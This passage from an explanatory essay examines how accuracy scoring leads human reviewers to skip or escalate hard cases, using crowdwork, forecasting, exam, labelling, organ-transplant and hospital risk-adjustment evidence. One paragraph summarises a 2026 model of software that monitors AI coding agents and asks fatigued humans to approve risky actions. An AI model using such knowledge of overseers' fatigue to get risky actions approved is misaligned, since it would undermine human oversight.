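Partial credit for escalating a case can bring the moderator's interest into line with the organisation's. Rearranging the condition shows that escalation is worthwhile when *p* is below *q* − *k*/*L*, so the credit *c* should equal *q* − *k*/*L*. That is 0.85 with the specialist and 0.65 with the slightly better colleague. A moderator who is right 70% of the time would then escalate to the specialist but decide the case themselves if only the colleague were available, as the organisation would want.

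The employer must know *q* and *L*, which is difficult because they vary between posts and colleagues. It could avoid estimating *q* by giving the first moderator a mark if the final decision is right and deducting a fraction of a mark for escalating. The moderator would then want the post to go to someone who would judge it well. But this ties one person's bonus to another's work, and somebody must still establish the right answer.

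The next reviewer's accuracy also depends on how many cases others escalate to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models software that watches AI coding agents and asks a person to approve risky actions. In the model, each request tires the person and makes them more likely to approve without thinking. The system is safest when the software escalates only some actions, so escalating more can make it less safe. The researchers did not test this on people.

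The same problem can mislead an employer who looks only at averages. Suppose the specialist is right on 95% of hard posts when ten arrive each day but on 85% when 20 do. Escalating all 20 still looks worthwhile, because each escalation costs $4 and prevents an average of $6 in errors, for a net gain of $40 a day. But escalating only ten would gain $60 a day. The second ten cost another $40 and prevent only $20 more in errors, because the extra work tires the specialist and lowers their accuracy across all 20 posts.

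### People who choose their own cases

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, have long been scored by their approval rate, the share of their submitted work that customers approve. Tasks a worker never takes don't affect the rate. Customers can reject finished work without paying or giving a reason, and each rejection lowers the rate. A low rate shuts workers out of better jobs. For example, *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) recruited only Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rate of at least 95%.

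In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 comments from American workers about rejection. The workers tended to favour short, simple tasks with clear standards, and to avoid requesters they didn't know. They preferred short tasks because a rejection after 25 minutes wastes more work than one after two. Some spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections. McInnis and colleagues point out that this caution limits the kinds of work requesters can get done and leaves workers with less variety and fewer chances to learn.

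These are workers' own accounts, and the researchers did not count the tasks that workers passed over. The workers were commenting on Amazon's terms of use, and about 70% of the comments on rejection came from two discussion threads that asked about it directly. We therefore can't tell from the study how common avoidance was. Amazon seems to have thought it was common. Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for these workers, quotes a company guide in its *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*. According to the guide, most workers "zealously guard their approval rating" and avoid requesters whose rejections seem unfair.

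Much of this avoidance comes from bad scoring rather than difficulty. A worker who skips a vague task may be able to do it but doubt that the requester will recognise good work. A moderator might skip posts covered by a confusing policy for the same reason, so an employer could use clusters of skipped posts to find rules that need rewriting.

American prosecutors have even more control over their caseload. A conviction rate is convictions divided by cases prosecuted, so it leaves out every case a prosecutor drops. Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer (2009), in *Convictions versus Conviction Rates*, point out that prosecutors who take only the strongest cases will have high rates, and call any system that uses the rate "liable to abuse". Counting convictions instead would remove the reward for dropping a winnable case but would also encourage prosecutors to bring weak ones, much as counting refusals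 as errors encourages moderators to guess.

Rasmusen and colleagues modelled a prosecutor who cares about the conviction rate, the number of convictions and personal goals. They also analysed county crime figures and a survey of all state prosecutors. After they allowed for other differences, prosecutors with larger budgets brought more cases and had higher conviction rates. This fits the idea that prosecutors with more money can prepare each case better, but it doesn't test whether they drop cases to protect their conviction rate. Dropping a weak case may also be the right decision, since the defendant may be innocent. Skipping a post is harder to defend that way, because someone or something still has to decide whether the post stays up.

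The clearest theory of how choosing cases affects a score comes from forecasting tournaments. Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that people who want a low average should skip questions that are more uncertain than their usual ones, even if they know the true probability exactly. To improve on an average of 0.09, a forecaster should answer only when the true probability is below 10% or above 90%. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen that average, whatever the outcome.

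The psychologist Philip Tetlock has advised forecasters to focus on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen object that if people need an answer to a hard question, a platform shouldn't reward forecasters for finding easier ones. The same objection applies to rewarding reviewers for choosing easier posts when their employer wants a person to check the hard ones.

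If a platform adds up scores instead of averaging them, people can gain by answering without thinking. Sempere and Lawsen showed that when a platform sums each forecaster's advantage over the others, even someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the crowd's average forecast than by leaving it blank. One of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on the platform Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying its crowd forecast without thinking. A moderator could similarly approve everything the AI proposes. If the AI is right on 96 posts in 100, the moderator earns 96 marks without reading the posts and has time to earn more on the next hundred.

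Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes how the site handles both problems in its tournaments. The site compares each forecast with other people's on the same question, gives zero for unanswered questions and adds up the results. Since the average score among those who answer is zero, forecasters gain by answering any question where they expect to beat the others, however uncertain it is. Metaculus makes prize money proportional to the square of the total to encourage people to answer every question. On many questions, it also hides the crowd's forecast at first so that nobody can copy it. An employer could likewise hide the AI's verdict until the moderator has given one, although comparing moderators would mean paying several people to read each post.

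Forecasters don't seem to have followed the theory very closely. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones. If good scores had come mainly from skipping questions, good forecasters would more likely have chosen fewer. But keen forecasters may both answer more questions and practise more, and someone can answer many questions and still skip the hardest.

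### Paying students to leave a question blank

A maths contest in Madrid provides a rare test of how the scoring of skipped questions affects skipping. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2018), in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, worked with the organisers to change the scoring for three years and collected 9,906 tests from students aged about 10 to 17. Each test had 25 questions with five possible answers, and a correct answer earned five points. On the first 13 questions, a wrong answer and a blank both earned nothing. On the last 12, a blank earned one point.

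A blank in the second part was worth a fifth of a correct answer, so *c* was 0.2. A blind guess among five answers has a 20% chance of being right. A student who could rule out even one answer would score higher, on average, by guessing than by leaving the question blank.

On average, the students left 0.65 of the first 13 questions blank (5%) and 4.82 of the last 12 (40%). Some may have been unable to rule out any answers, in which case leaving a blank did not lower their expected score. The questions that rewarded blanks always came last, so tiredness or lack of time could explain part of the increase, although the researchers had tried to make the two parts equally hard. Even so, the increase is much larger than one would expect from a reward that only matched the average score from a blind guess.

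When leaving a question blank earned a reward, girls left 5.40 questions blank and boys 4.51, a wider gap than on the unrewarded questions. Caution probably explains much of this, since Iriberri and Rey-Biel surveyed the students and found that differences in willingness to take risks explained most of it. The gap was largest among the strongest students, and the reward for blanks moved girls down about ten extra places in the ranking.

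An employer who gives credit for refusals should therefore expect equally skilled reviewers to refuse at different rates, and the cautious ones to lose marks by refusing too often. Taking marks off for errors could make this worse. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite work showing that cautious people leave more blanks when a wrong answer loses points than when a blank earns them, even if the two rules are equivalent for someone who cares only about their average score. Moderators who could lose a quarter of their pay may be much more cautious than children in a maths contest.

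### Labellers who could skip

The closest direct measurement of skipping under a score comes from people who label data for AI systems. Shah and Zhou wanted workers to answer only when they were confident, so they added an "I'm not sure" option and based pay on answers to seeded questions. In one version with three seeded questions, the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles for each correct answer, stays the same for each "I'm not sure", and falls to zero after any wrong answer.

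Answering a seeded question has a chance *p* of doubling the reward, so it multiplies the expected reward by 2*p*, which is an increase only when *p* is above 50%. To set the cut-off at another level *T*, the employer multiplies the reward by 1/*T* for each correct answer. Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only payment rule that makes workers answer exactly when their confidence is above *T* and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong.

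Adding up marks, with *T* marks for each skip, would create the same cut-off but pay more to people who make no effort. With a maximum of 80 cents, a cut-off of 50% and two possible answers per question, someone who guessed at random or skipped everything would earn an average of 40 cents, compared with 10 cents under the doubling rule.

Shah and Zhou tried the doubling method in nine tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and transcribing speech. For each task, they recruited three groups of 35 workers. One group couldn't skip questions, one could, and one could skip and was also asked how confident they were. The workers who could skip made far fewer errors among the questions they attempted, for about the same total pay or less. When they combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the multiple-choice tasks, skipping usually reduced overall errors, often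 by half or more.

This shows that skipping can improve the work when an employer rewards it sensibly and several people see each question. It doesn't show what happens when an employer scores people and leaves skipped questions out of the score, because the study tested the skip option and the payment rule together. The workers also saw the rule only briefly, and Shah and Zhou did not expect them to understand it fully.

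Shah and Zhou's method would be harsh for a moderator with one monthly bonus. A single mistake would wipe out the bonus, and someone who is right 95% of the time and answers 20 seeded cases has a 36% chance of getting them all right. Shah and Zhou's workers could do dozens of small tasks a day, so their luck would even out much sooner.

According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models were told in December 2024 to stop skipping questions far outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to make the ratings more accurate, because a better-qualified person would get the question. Google said that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly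 affect its algorithms. A ban like this prevents raters from avoiding hard questions, but it also prevents them from leaving those questions to someone better qualified. Engadget gives no figures on whether accuracy changed.

Reviewers may also skip too little if only completed reviews earn a reward. In *change steward badge requirements to promote use of skip*, a user of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange complained that volunteer reviewers avoided the "Skip" button because skips didn't count toward a badge. The user suggested requiring at least 25% skips, but reviewers could reach 25% by skipping posts they understood. The complaint is also only one person's impression.

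There seems to be no published study of whether content moderators, or other people who review AI output, skip or escalate more cases after an employer starts scoring their accuracy. Shah and Zhou's labellers and the Madrid students show that people respond when skipping is rewarded, but any estimate of how far a moderator would go to protect a monthly score would be a guess.

### How avoidance would show in a log

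An employer with a complete review log could find out whether scoring leads moderators to avoid hard posts. It would first need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what the moderator did, such as how often a panel of experts disagrees about similar posts. It could then compare refusal rates for easy and hard posts before and after scoring begins. If refusals of easy posts stay at 2% while refusals of hard ones rise from 10% to 30%, scoring has probably changed which posts moderators take, especially if nothing similar happens in an unscored team.

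The "before" period matters because people choose among cases even without a score. In the workshop on checking an AI grader, Faas and colleagues found that participants picked out unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worst on those. If such reviewers chose more routine answers once they were scored, a log that began on the day scoring started would not show the change.

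Good triage could produce the same rise in refusals of hard posts. By Franc and colleagues' result, a moderator protecting a bonus and one trying to keep mistakes off the platform should both refuse the hardest posts first. The employer can better tell them apart by looking at how they behave near a target.

Suppose a moderator needs 95% on 50 audited decisions a month to earn a bonus, and can see the running score. That allows two errors. A moderator who has already made two in the first 40 would lose the bonus with one more, and so has a strong reason to skip or escalate anything doubtful. A moderator with no errors has room to take risks, and one with six has already lost the bonus and gains nothing by skipping or escalating. If moderators skip or escalate most when one more error would lose them the bonus, and do so less for the same kind of post when the bonus is safe or lost, they are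 probably protecting their scores, because the difficulty of a post and the skill of the specialist don't depend on the moderator's earlier errors.

Comparing moderators on the same dates would help to rule out tiredness and end-of-month workloads as explanations. A cluster of final scores just above 95% would be weaker evidence of avoiding hard cases, since moderators could also produce it by taking extra care near the target.

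The employer would still have to find out what happened to the refused posts. Experts could judge a sample and compare the accuracy of whoever decided those posts (an estimate of *q*) with the first moderator's accuracy on similar posts (an estimate of *p*). If the AI's verdict stood because no person decided a post, *q* is the AI's accuracy on posts of that kind, which may be well below its average accuracy.

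Moderators can also avoid a post without pressing "skip", for instance by letting its timer run out or asking to move to an easier queue. The log therefore needs to record every post a moderator opens and every change of queue. If the employer responds by counting refusals as errors, the refusals will probably disappear from the log whether or not moderators know what to do with the hard posts. Quick decisions and more mistakes on those posts would then suggest that moderators had started guessing.

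## What changed when hospitals were scored on refusals or excused for the hardest cases

Overseers of American transplant medicine have tried two remedies that an employer might consider. In 2017, they began excusing hospitals for some of the riskiest kidney transplants, and in 2023 they began scoring hospitals on the organs they refuse.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) oversees transplant centres. When a donor dies, its rules rank waiting patients, and each patient's centre accepts or refuses the organ. A refused kidney is offered to the next patient, often at another centre. This takes time, and some kidneys go unused because no centre accepts them.

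From 1987, an OPTN committee judged transplant centres by how many patients and transplanted organs survived the first year after transplant, according to Shepherd's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021). The committee has adjusted the results for risk since 1992, and it flags centres for review if they do much worse than predicted. Refusing an organ or taking a patient off the waiting list did not count against a centre.

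In 2007, Medicare made funding depend on similar results. Schold (2014) notes in *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation* that kidney transplants had increased every year from 1989 to 2006, then levelled off at about 17,000 a year. Scoring may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence because the shortage of donors also limits the total.

### What low-rated centres did next

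The best evidence of avoidance comes from centres that had scored badly. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, followed 203 kidney centres through six reports between 2007 and 2009. The 46 centres that did significantly worse than expected at least once later did an average of 22 fewer transplants, while the others did about eight more.

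These centres transplanted fewer kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage, as one would expect if they were avoiding risk. But they also did fewer transplants from living donors, which are usually safer, and treated fewer privately insured patients. Insurers can use the scores to choose centres, so some of the decline may have come from insurers and patients going elsewhere. The averages imply that the low-rated centres did about 1,030 fewer transplants in total and the others about 1,220 more. Some of this may have been a useful shift of patients and organs to better centres.

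A later study by Schold examined removals from the waiting list among almost 316,000 people who were waiting for a kidney between 2007 and 2014. According to Medical Xpress' *Does greater scrutiny of transplant centers create disparities for the sickest patients?* (2016), low-rated centres removed patients at a rate about 60% higher than other centres, after adjustment for patients' characteristics. The patients they removed were less likely to die afterwards than those removed by other centres, which suggests that they were healthier. This is harder to explain by insurers or patients going elsewhere, and looks more like centres becoming choosier.

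If transplant centres were avoiding recognised risks to protect their scores, it was probably a poor way to do so. In *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality*, Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues (2016) examined 229 centres and defined high-risk kidneys as the worst 15% on an index of donor risk. These kidneys failed more often, but the relationship disappeared after risk adjustment, and centres that used many of them scored no worse than others. A centre with 60% more failures than expected with high-risk kidneys, but normal results with the rest, would have had a less than 10% chance of being flagged.

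The researchers also simulated transplanting the kidneys that centres currently discard, and the centres' scores hardly changed. The simulation assumed that these kidneys would do as well as similar ones that surgeons had accepted. Surgeons may have rejected some for faults that the records don't show, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of unrecorded faults than about the effect of recorded risks.

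Doctors can still avoid risky kidneys because they wrongly believe that the score punishes them for using them. *Update Criteria for Post-Transplant Graft Survival Metrics* (Shepherd, 2024), an OPTN proposal, reports that the committee reviewed nine recent articles and found no definitive evidence that fear of being flagged made centres avoid risk. The committee still thought that this belief could be a barrier to transplants.

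### Excusing centres for the riskiest kidneys

Under the exemption, which began on 1 March 2017, the committee would flag a kidney centre only if it failed the test both on all its transplants and with the riskiest ones left out. The riskiest were transplants of high-risk kidneys into patients in the worst fifth for expected survival. The committee's chair hoped that this would save kidneys that centres were discarding, according to UNOS, which ran the network under a government contract.

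*Association between changes in Membership and Professional Standards Committee review criteria* (Wey, Salkowski and colleagues, 2020) compared almost 22,000 donors from before and after the change. It measured how many of each donor's kidneys were transplanted and how often centres accepted offers.

| | Change in odds after the exemption | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| More kidneys transplanted, high-risk donors | up 27% | up 6% to up 53% |
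| More kidneys transplanted, other donors | up 20% | up 4% to up 38% |
| Offer accepted, high-risk donors | up 4% | down 5% to up 14% |
| Offer accepted, other donors | up 2% | down 3% to up 7% |
| Offer accepted, high-risk donor and high-risk patient | down 1% | down 12% to up 12% |

Centres used about 137 more high-risk kidneys in the first year than expected from the earlier pattern. But they also used more of the kidneys that the exemption didn't cover, and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Acceptance didn't change for the offers that the committee most wanted to encourage.

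Use of high-risk kidneys began to rise about three months before the exemption took effect. The committee had approved it in October 2016, so some centres might have acted early. The acceptance figures cover only kidneys that some centre eventually took, so they could have missed an effect on kidneys that every centre would once have refused. The exemption probably did little, but with no comparison group the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

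Few centres had much to gain from the 2017 exemption. In Snyder and colleagues' data, flagging centres only if they also failed on lower-risk kidneys would have reduced the number flagged from 30 to 25, and the exemption covered fewer transplants than that rule would have. It also applied only to the committee's review, while Medicare ran its own and could withdraw funding. Wey and colleagues suggest that the staff who answered offers may not have known about the exemption, and that doctors may refuse high-risk kidneys because these kidneys fail more often, regardless of how centres are scored.

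An employer that exempts hard posts from its moderators' accuracy scores could run into each of these problems. The exemption may change nothing if moderators don't hear about it, if a client still penalises the outsourcing firm for the same mistakes, or if moderators skip those posts because the content is distressing or the policy is unclear.

An exemption could also make reviewers less careful. In English bowel surgery, death rates fell only for the operations that counted towards surgeons' scores, though scoring may not have been the cause. An employer should therefore keep auditing exempt posts, even if the results don't affect anyone's pay. The OPTN committee similarly reviewed all of a flagged centre's transplants, including the exempt ones.

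New York left patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published angioplasty results. These patients were in the group with the widest treatment gap between states that published results and states that didn't. The exemption removes their deaths from a doctor's published record altogether, so it gives doctors a clearer assurance than the kidney exemption did. A rise in angioplasty among New York's shock patients would not by itself show that the exemption worked, since treatment might also have risen elsewhere.

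### Making a bad score harder to get

In July 2022, the committee replaced one-year survival with two measures, one of whether the transplanted organ survives the first 90 days and one of whether an organ that does so lasts the rest of the year. Malamon, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance*, objected that splitting the year makes programmes more likely to fail through bad luck. In the spring 2022 reports, 52 programmes had at least 75% more failures than expected over the whole year. Under the new measures, 70 did for the first 90 days and 30 for the rest of the year. The researchers predicted more flagged programmes and more avoidance of hard cases.

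Flags for poor survival instead fell by about half, according to Shepherd, probably because the committee had also made each test harder to fail. The objection is still relevant to employers, because a moderator with weekly targets is more likely to miss one through bad luck than a moderator with one monthly target.

The OPTN's board went further in November 2024. Until then, the committee had flagged a centre for adult transplants if it was more likely than not that its failures were over 75% above the expected number. The board raised that threshold to 125%. In the January 2024 data, the change would have cut flags from 42 to 14.

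A looser threshold misses some centres that need attention. Shepherd describes 47 centres that received inquiries after being flagged in July 2022. Eleven were still under review over a year later, and four of those would not have been flagged under the new threshold in any report up to January 2024. The three centres whose problems were serious enough to warrant a visit by other transplant professionals would all still have been flagged, though one or more might have been flagged six months later.

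By July 2025, the committee was flagging 18 active centres for poor survival (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025, *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview*). When a member asked that month whether transplants had increased since the change, staff said a November report would include those figures (OPTN, 2025). The fall in flags follows directly from the new threshold, so it can't show whether centres became more willing to take risks.

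The equivalent for an employer would be to withhold bonuses only from moderators with very poor scores. Most moderators would then have less reason to avoid hard posts, but the employer would need another way to find careless moderators who score just above the cutoff.

### Scoring the organs that centres refuse

Since July 2023, the committee has also scored centres on how many organs they accept. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which calculates the scores, predicts how many offers a typical centre would have accepted, adjusting for the donor, the patient, the distance between them and how many times others have already refused the organ. According to SRTR, a centre's score is the number of offers it accepted plus two, divided by the number expected plus two. Adding two stops small numbers from producing extreme scores.

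Transplant Quality Corner's *Organ Offer Acceptance Rate Ratios* (2023), a guide for transplant centres, includes this sample report:

| Kidneys offered | Offers | Accepted | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,030 | 29 | 26.9 | 1.07 |
| Medium risk | 6,008 | 28 | 53.4 | 0.54 |
| High risk | 1,274 | 1 | 7.7 | 0.31 |
| All | 8,312 | 58 | 87.9 | 0.67 |

This centre accepted slightly more low-risk kidneys than expected but far fewer of the others. The committee would still not flag it, because centres for adult patients are flagged only if their ratio is probably below 0.30. If these were a full year's figures, the centre would be flagged only if it accepted about 25 kidneys or fewer when a typical centre would take 88.

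An employer could score moderators' skips the same way. If colleagues would have decided 80 posts in a moderator's queue and the moderator decides 60, adding 2 to each number gives a ratio of 62 to 82, or 0.76. Skipping posts that nearly everyone skips would barely lower the ratio, which is fairer than counting every skip as an error. But if every moderator avoids posts in one dialect, the expected number of decisions on those posts falls too, and the ratio won't show the problem.

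Transplant centres are commonly reluctant to accept suboptimal kidneys. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys*, a 2026 study of 193 centres, found that the median centre accepted kidneys from only 7.2% of the suboptimal donors it was offered. A quarter of centres accepted 4.6% or fewer, and another quarter accepted 10.8% or more. All the centres were subject to the same national measures, so scoring alone is unlikely to explain these differences.

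The ratio also leaves out any organ that nobody accepts. More than 20% of recovered kidneys go unused, according to an OPTN briefing paper, and the ratio does not penalise centres for refusing them. An employer would make the same mistake if it counted a skip only when another moderator later decided the post, because it would leave out posts that no person ever reviewed.

Even well-informed refusals are partly random. UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices* describes an experiment in which 57 kidney surgeons and kidney specialists answered simulated offers over two weeks. Two offers in the second week repeated earlier ones with only the names changed, and about 20% of the doctors changed their answer to each, in no consistent direction. A refusal score therefore needs to be based on many decisions, and one unexpected skip is weak evidence that a moderator is protecting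 their accuracy score.

### Refusing in advance

A centre can use offer filters to raise its ratio without accepting another organ, because the ratio excludes blocked offers. The filters let it block kidneys it doesn't expect to want, such as those from older donors far away.

Suppose the centre in the sample report filters out offers from which it accepted no kidneys but a typical centre would have accepted 30. It still does 58 transplants, but the expected number falls from 87.9 to 57.9, so its ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.00. The ratio rises most when the centre blocks kidneys that others would have used. Filtering out kidneys that nobody would accept hardly changes it, because the expected number of acceptances from them is already close to zero.

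This can still be good triage, because a blocked kidney reaches a willing centre sooner. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists greater use of filters among the measure's aims in its notice *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio*. But patients at the centre using the filter may lose out, since they might have done well with a kidney that it blocked.

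Centres used filters heavily even before the measure began. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 128 kidney programmes, or 55%, turned on at least one filter, and filters blocked an average of 49% of each programme's offers. In June 2023, the OPTN's board decided to turn filters on by default for adult kidney programmes, which can change them or opt out. The proposal based each centre's default filters on its past decisions. If a centre had been refusing risky kidneys to protect its survival score, the filters could block similar offers automatically and keep them from counting as refusals in its acceptance score.

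Acceptance rates can rise without a matching rise in transplants, as happened in an OPTN project to help centres prepare for the measure. According to OPTN (2023), participating heart centres raised their acceptance rates by 43% with no fall in transplants, and liver centres raised theirs by 46% while doing slightly fewer transplants. Kidney centres raised theirs by 21% with only a slight increase in transplants, and by the end 46 of the 49 kidney centres were using filters. Because kidney transplants barely increased, most of the rise in the kidney centres' acceptance rates must have come from receiving fewer offers.

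At lung centres, by contrast, the acceptance rate fell by 11% while transplants rose slightly, apparently because a new allocation system sent the centres more offers. The project measured simple acceptance rates, whereas the official ratio adjusts for difficulty, so a change in the number of offers should affect the official score less. That score can still change a lot when centres filter out usable organs.

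No published study seems to isolate the measure's effect on acceptance across the country. In July 2025, the committee flagged 25 active centres for low acceptance, and 17 of them were already under review or had left review within the past year. The scores cover the past year of offers, so this overlap may partly reflect old behaviour. A Medicare payment model that rewards kidney centres for both volume and acceptance will make the measure's effect harder to identify.

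Moderators can also filter out hard posts by choosing which languages, topics or queues they work on. If an employer scores skips but not those choices, skips may fall while the same hard posts go undecided. The employer should count the posts that each moderator's settings exclude and check who decides them. It should also track how many hard posts people decide correctly, because the skip rate can fall without that number rising.

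### Patients who leave the list

The last of the new measures, added in July 2024, compares deaths among a centre's waiting patients with the number expected. It addresses the kind of removals that Schold found, because SRTR still counts deaths among patients the centre has taken off the list, unless they transfer to another centre or recover. SRTR follows recovered patients for another 60 days.

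Employers could keep a skipped post on the first moderator's record until another reviewer took responsibility for it, just as a patient stays on a centre's record until they transfer. Moderators could then pass a post to a specialist without penalty but couldn't improve their scores by leaving it to the AI.

A centre can still avoid a sick patient by never putting them on the list. The committee considered measuring how many referred patients each centre adds, but rejected this because the OPTN had no authority to collect the data. Some commenters worried that the new measures would discourage centres from listing sick patients. An employer can avoid this gap by logging every post the AI flags.

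## Whether a score can be adjusted for difficulty

Aman's employer seems to have counted an ambiguous post about the war in Tigray the same as an obvious one. An employer could instead adjust scores for difficulty, so that moderators don't lose marks for having a harder queue. New York has adjusted surgeons' scores for difficulty since its first report cards, and statisticians still disagree about how well such adjustments work.

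### From predicted risks to a score

A model calculates the expected number of deaths in the observed-to-expected ratio. It uses past patients' records to estimate how much each recorded risk, such as age or diabetes, raises the chance of death, and then predicts each new patient's risk. The sum of these predictions across a surgeon's patients is the number of deaths expected if a typical surgeon had treated them.

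Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 patients. A model estimates a 1% risk of dying for 120 of them, 2% for 60 and 8% for 20, so it predicts 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 4 deaths. If five patients die, the observed-to-expected ratio is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25. American states that publish surgeons' results multiply this ratio by the statewide death rate, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*. In a state where 2% of patients die, the surgeon's adjusted death rate is 2.5%.

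The surgeon's raw death rate is also 2.5%, because these patients were no sicker than the state's average patient. If they had been sicker and the model had predicted eight deaths, the same five deaths would have given a ratio of 0.625 and an adjusted rate of 1.25%.

An employer can do the same with moderators' errors. If typical moderators get 2% of easy posts and 30% of hard ones wrong, the employer should expect 7.6 errors from a queue of 80 easy posts and 20 hard ones. A moderator who makes eight has a ratio of 1.05.

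The ratio compares each moderator with a typical one on the same queue, so comparing the ratios of two moderators whose queues differ can mislead. Suppose a moderator gets 1% of easy posts wrong and 36% of hard ones. In the queue above, that moderator makes eight errors on average, slightly more than a typical moderator. In a queue of 98 easy posts and two hard ones, the same moderator averages 1.7 errors and a typical one 2.56, for a ratio of 0.66. Even if the employer records difficulty perfectly, moderators who are relatively weak on hard posts can improve their ratios by avoiding them.

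### When adjustment makes a comparison worse

Adjustment can only account for factors that were recorded. Critics of New York's report cards made this point about frail patients, and Leivaditis and colleagues advise treating adjusted results as estimates for the same reason. Another problem arises when hospitals record the same risk in different ways.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that have identical patients and equally good care. Each admits 7,000 people, of whom 1,500 die. Hospital A correctly records patients' other illnesses. Hospital B leaves many of them out, so its patients look healthier than they are and the model predicts only 743 deaths. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths is therefore 1.0 for hospital A and 2.02 for hospital B, although a simple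 count of deaths would have shown that they were equal. This can happen without anyone at hospital B cheating, and deliberately exaggerating patients' illnesses would have made its ratio look better.

A risk factor can also distort a score even when everyone records it accurately. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some English hospitals were admitting people with minor problems as emergencies, partly to meet waiting-time targets. A model that treats emergency admission as a sign of high risk predicts too many deaths at those hospitals and makes them look better than they are.

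Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in four English hospitals. In all four, being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by more than the model allowed for, but the excess ranged from 38% to 355% depending on the hospital and year. The mismatch for recorded illnesses was much smaller, and it faded as the hospitals kept fuller records.

The researchers offer a useful test of a risk factor: whether its recorded value would change if the patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age would stay the same, but the list of other illnesses might change. In moderation, a post's language and length are the same whoever reviews it, but a difficulty rating from the moderator's team leader may change with the reviewer.

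In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied for the Imperial College London unit that had developed the ratios. They called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial, and argued that what matters is how much errors affect real ratios. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites evidence that ignoring patients' other illnesses moved the ratio by more than 5 points, on a scale where 100 is average, in only 16% of hospital trusts. This limits how much poor recording of illnesses could distort the ratio at most trusts, but one in six is still a lot if a bad score has serious consequences. The evidence also doesn't cover emergency admissions, where Mohammed and colleagues found the larger mismatch.

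Employers can catch some of these problems by plotting actual and predicted errors separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) did this with deaths at an English hospital trust whose ratio had jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. Actual deaths had stayed steady, so the jump came from a fall in predicted deaths. Either the trust was treating healthier patients or its staff were recording less about them. If a moderator's ratio worsens while the number of errors stays the same, the employer should check its difficulty estimates before blaming the moderator.

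### Rankings that depend on the method

Statisticians can also produce different rankings from the same records. They can estimate what a hospital's death rate would be with a standard mix of patients, instead of predicting deaths among its own patients. This makes hospitals easier to compare, but it requires each one to have treated every kind of patient. *Direct risk standardisation* found that none of 146 English hospitals had, and proposed a new version of the method. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional version were not among the worst 40 under the new one. The choice of method doesn't always matter this much, since the new version agreed closely with England's official observed-to-expected ratios.

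A systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer care*, found only six studies that had recalculated death rates using different adjustments. It repeats one writer's joking suggestion that a hospital might try several methods and publish the result that makes it look best.

Rankings are unstable even when the method stays the same. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Measures* compared American hospitals' ranks in two overlapping periods. When the hospitals were divided into ten equal groups, 70% changed group, and with three groups, 34% did. If the rankings had been random, about 90% and 67% would have changed. The scores therefore contained real information, but far too little to justify paying the top tenth of hospitals more than the next tenth.

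### Too few cases

Much of this instability comes from small numbers. In the first example, a surgeon with four expected deaths had five. An exactly average surgeon would have five or more about 37% of the time, so a ratio of 1.25 is almost no evidence of poor surgery.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how often published death rates in the UK would identify a bad surgeon. For colon cancer, the median surgeon had done 55 operations over three years, and about 3% of patients died. The data would identify a surgeon with three times that death rate only about 20% of the time, and raising this to 90% would take more than 200 operations. Deaths after thyroid surgery are so rare that a whole career would probably be too short to identify a surgeon with five times the usual rate. The official data covered more than 3,000 surgeons doing six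 kinds of operation and rated all but one as acceptable, which did not surprise Harrison and colleagues.

Even whole hospitals often do too few operations to be judged by their death rates. Dimick and colleagues (2004) calculated that a hospital needs at least 219 bypass operations or 2,668 hip replacements. Ninety percent of the hospitals that did bypass surgery reached the minimum, but fewer than 1% of those that replaced hips did. In a study of 2,724 doctors in Illinois, cited in *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, individual scores had a median reliability of 0.1, meaning that about a tenth of the variation in a typical score reflected real differences between doctors.

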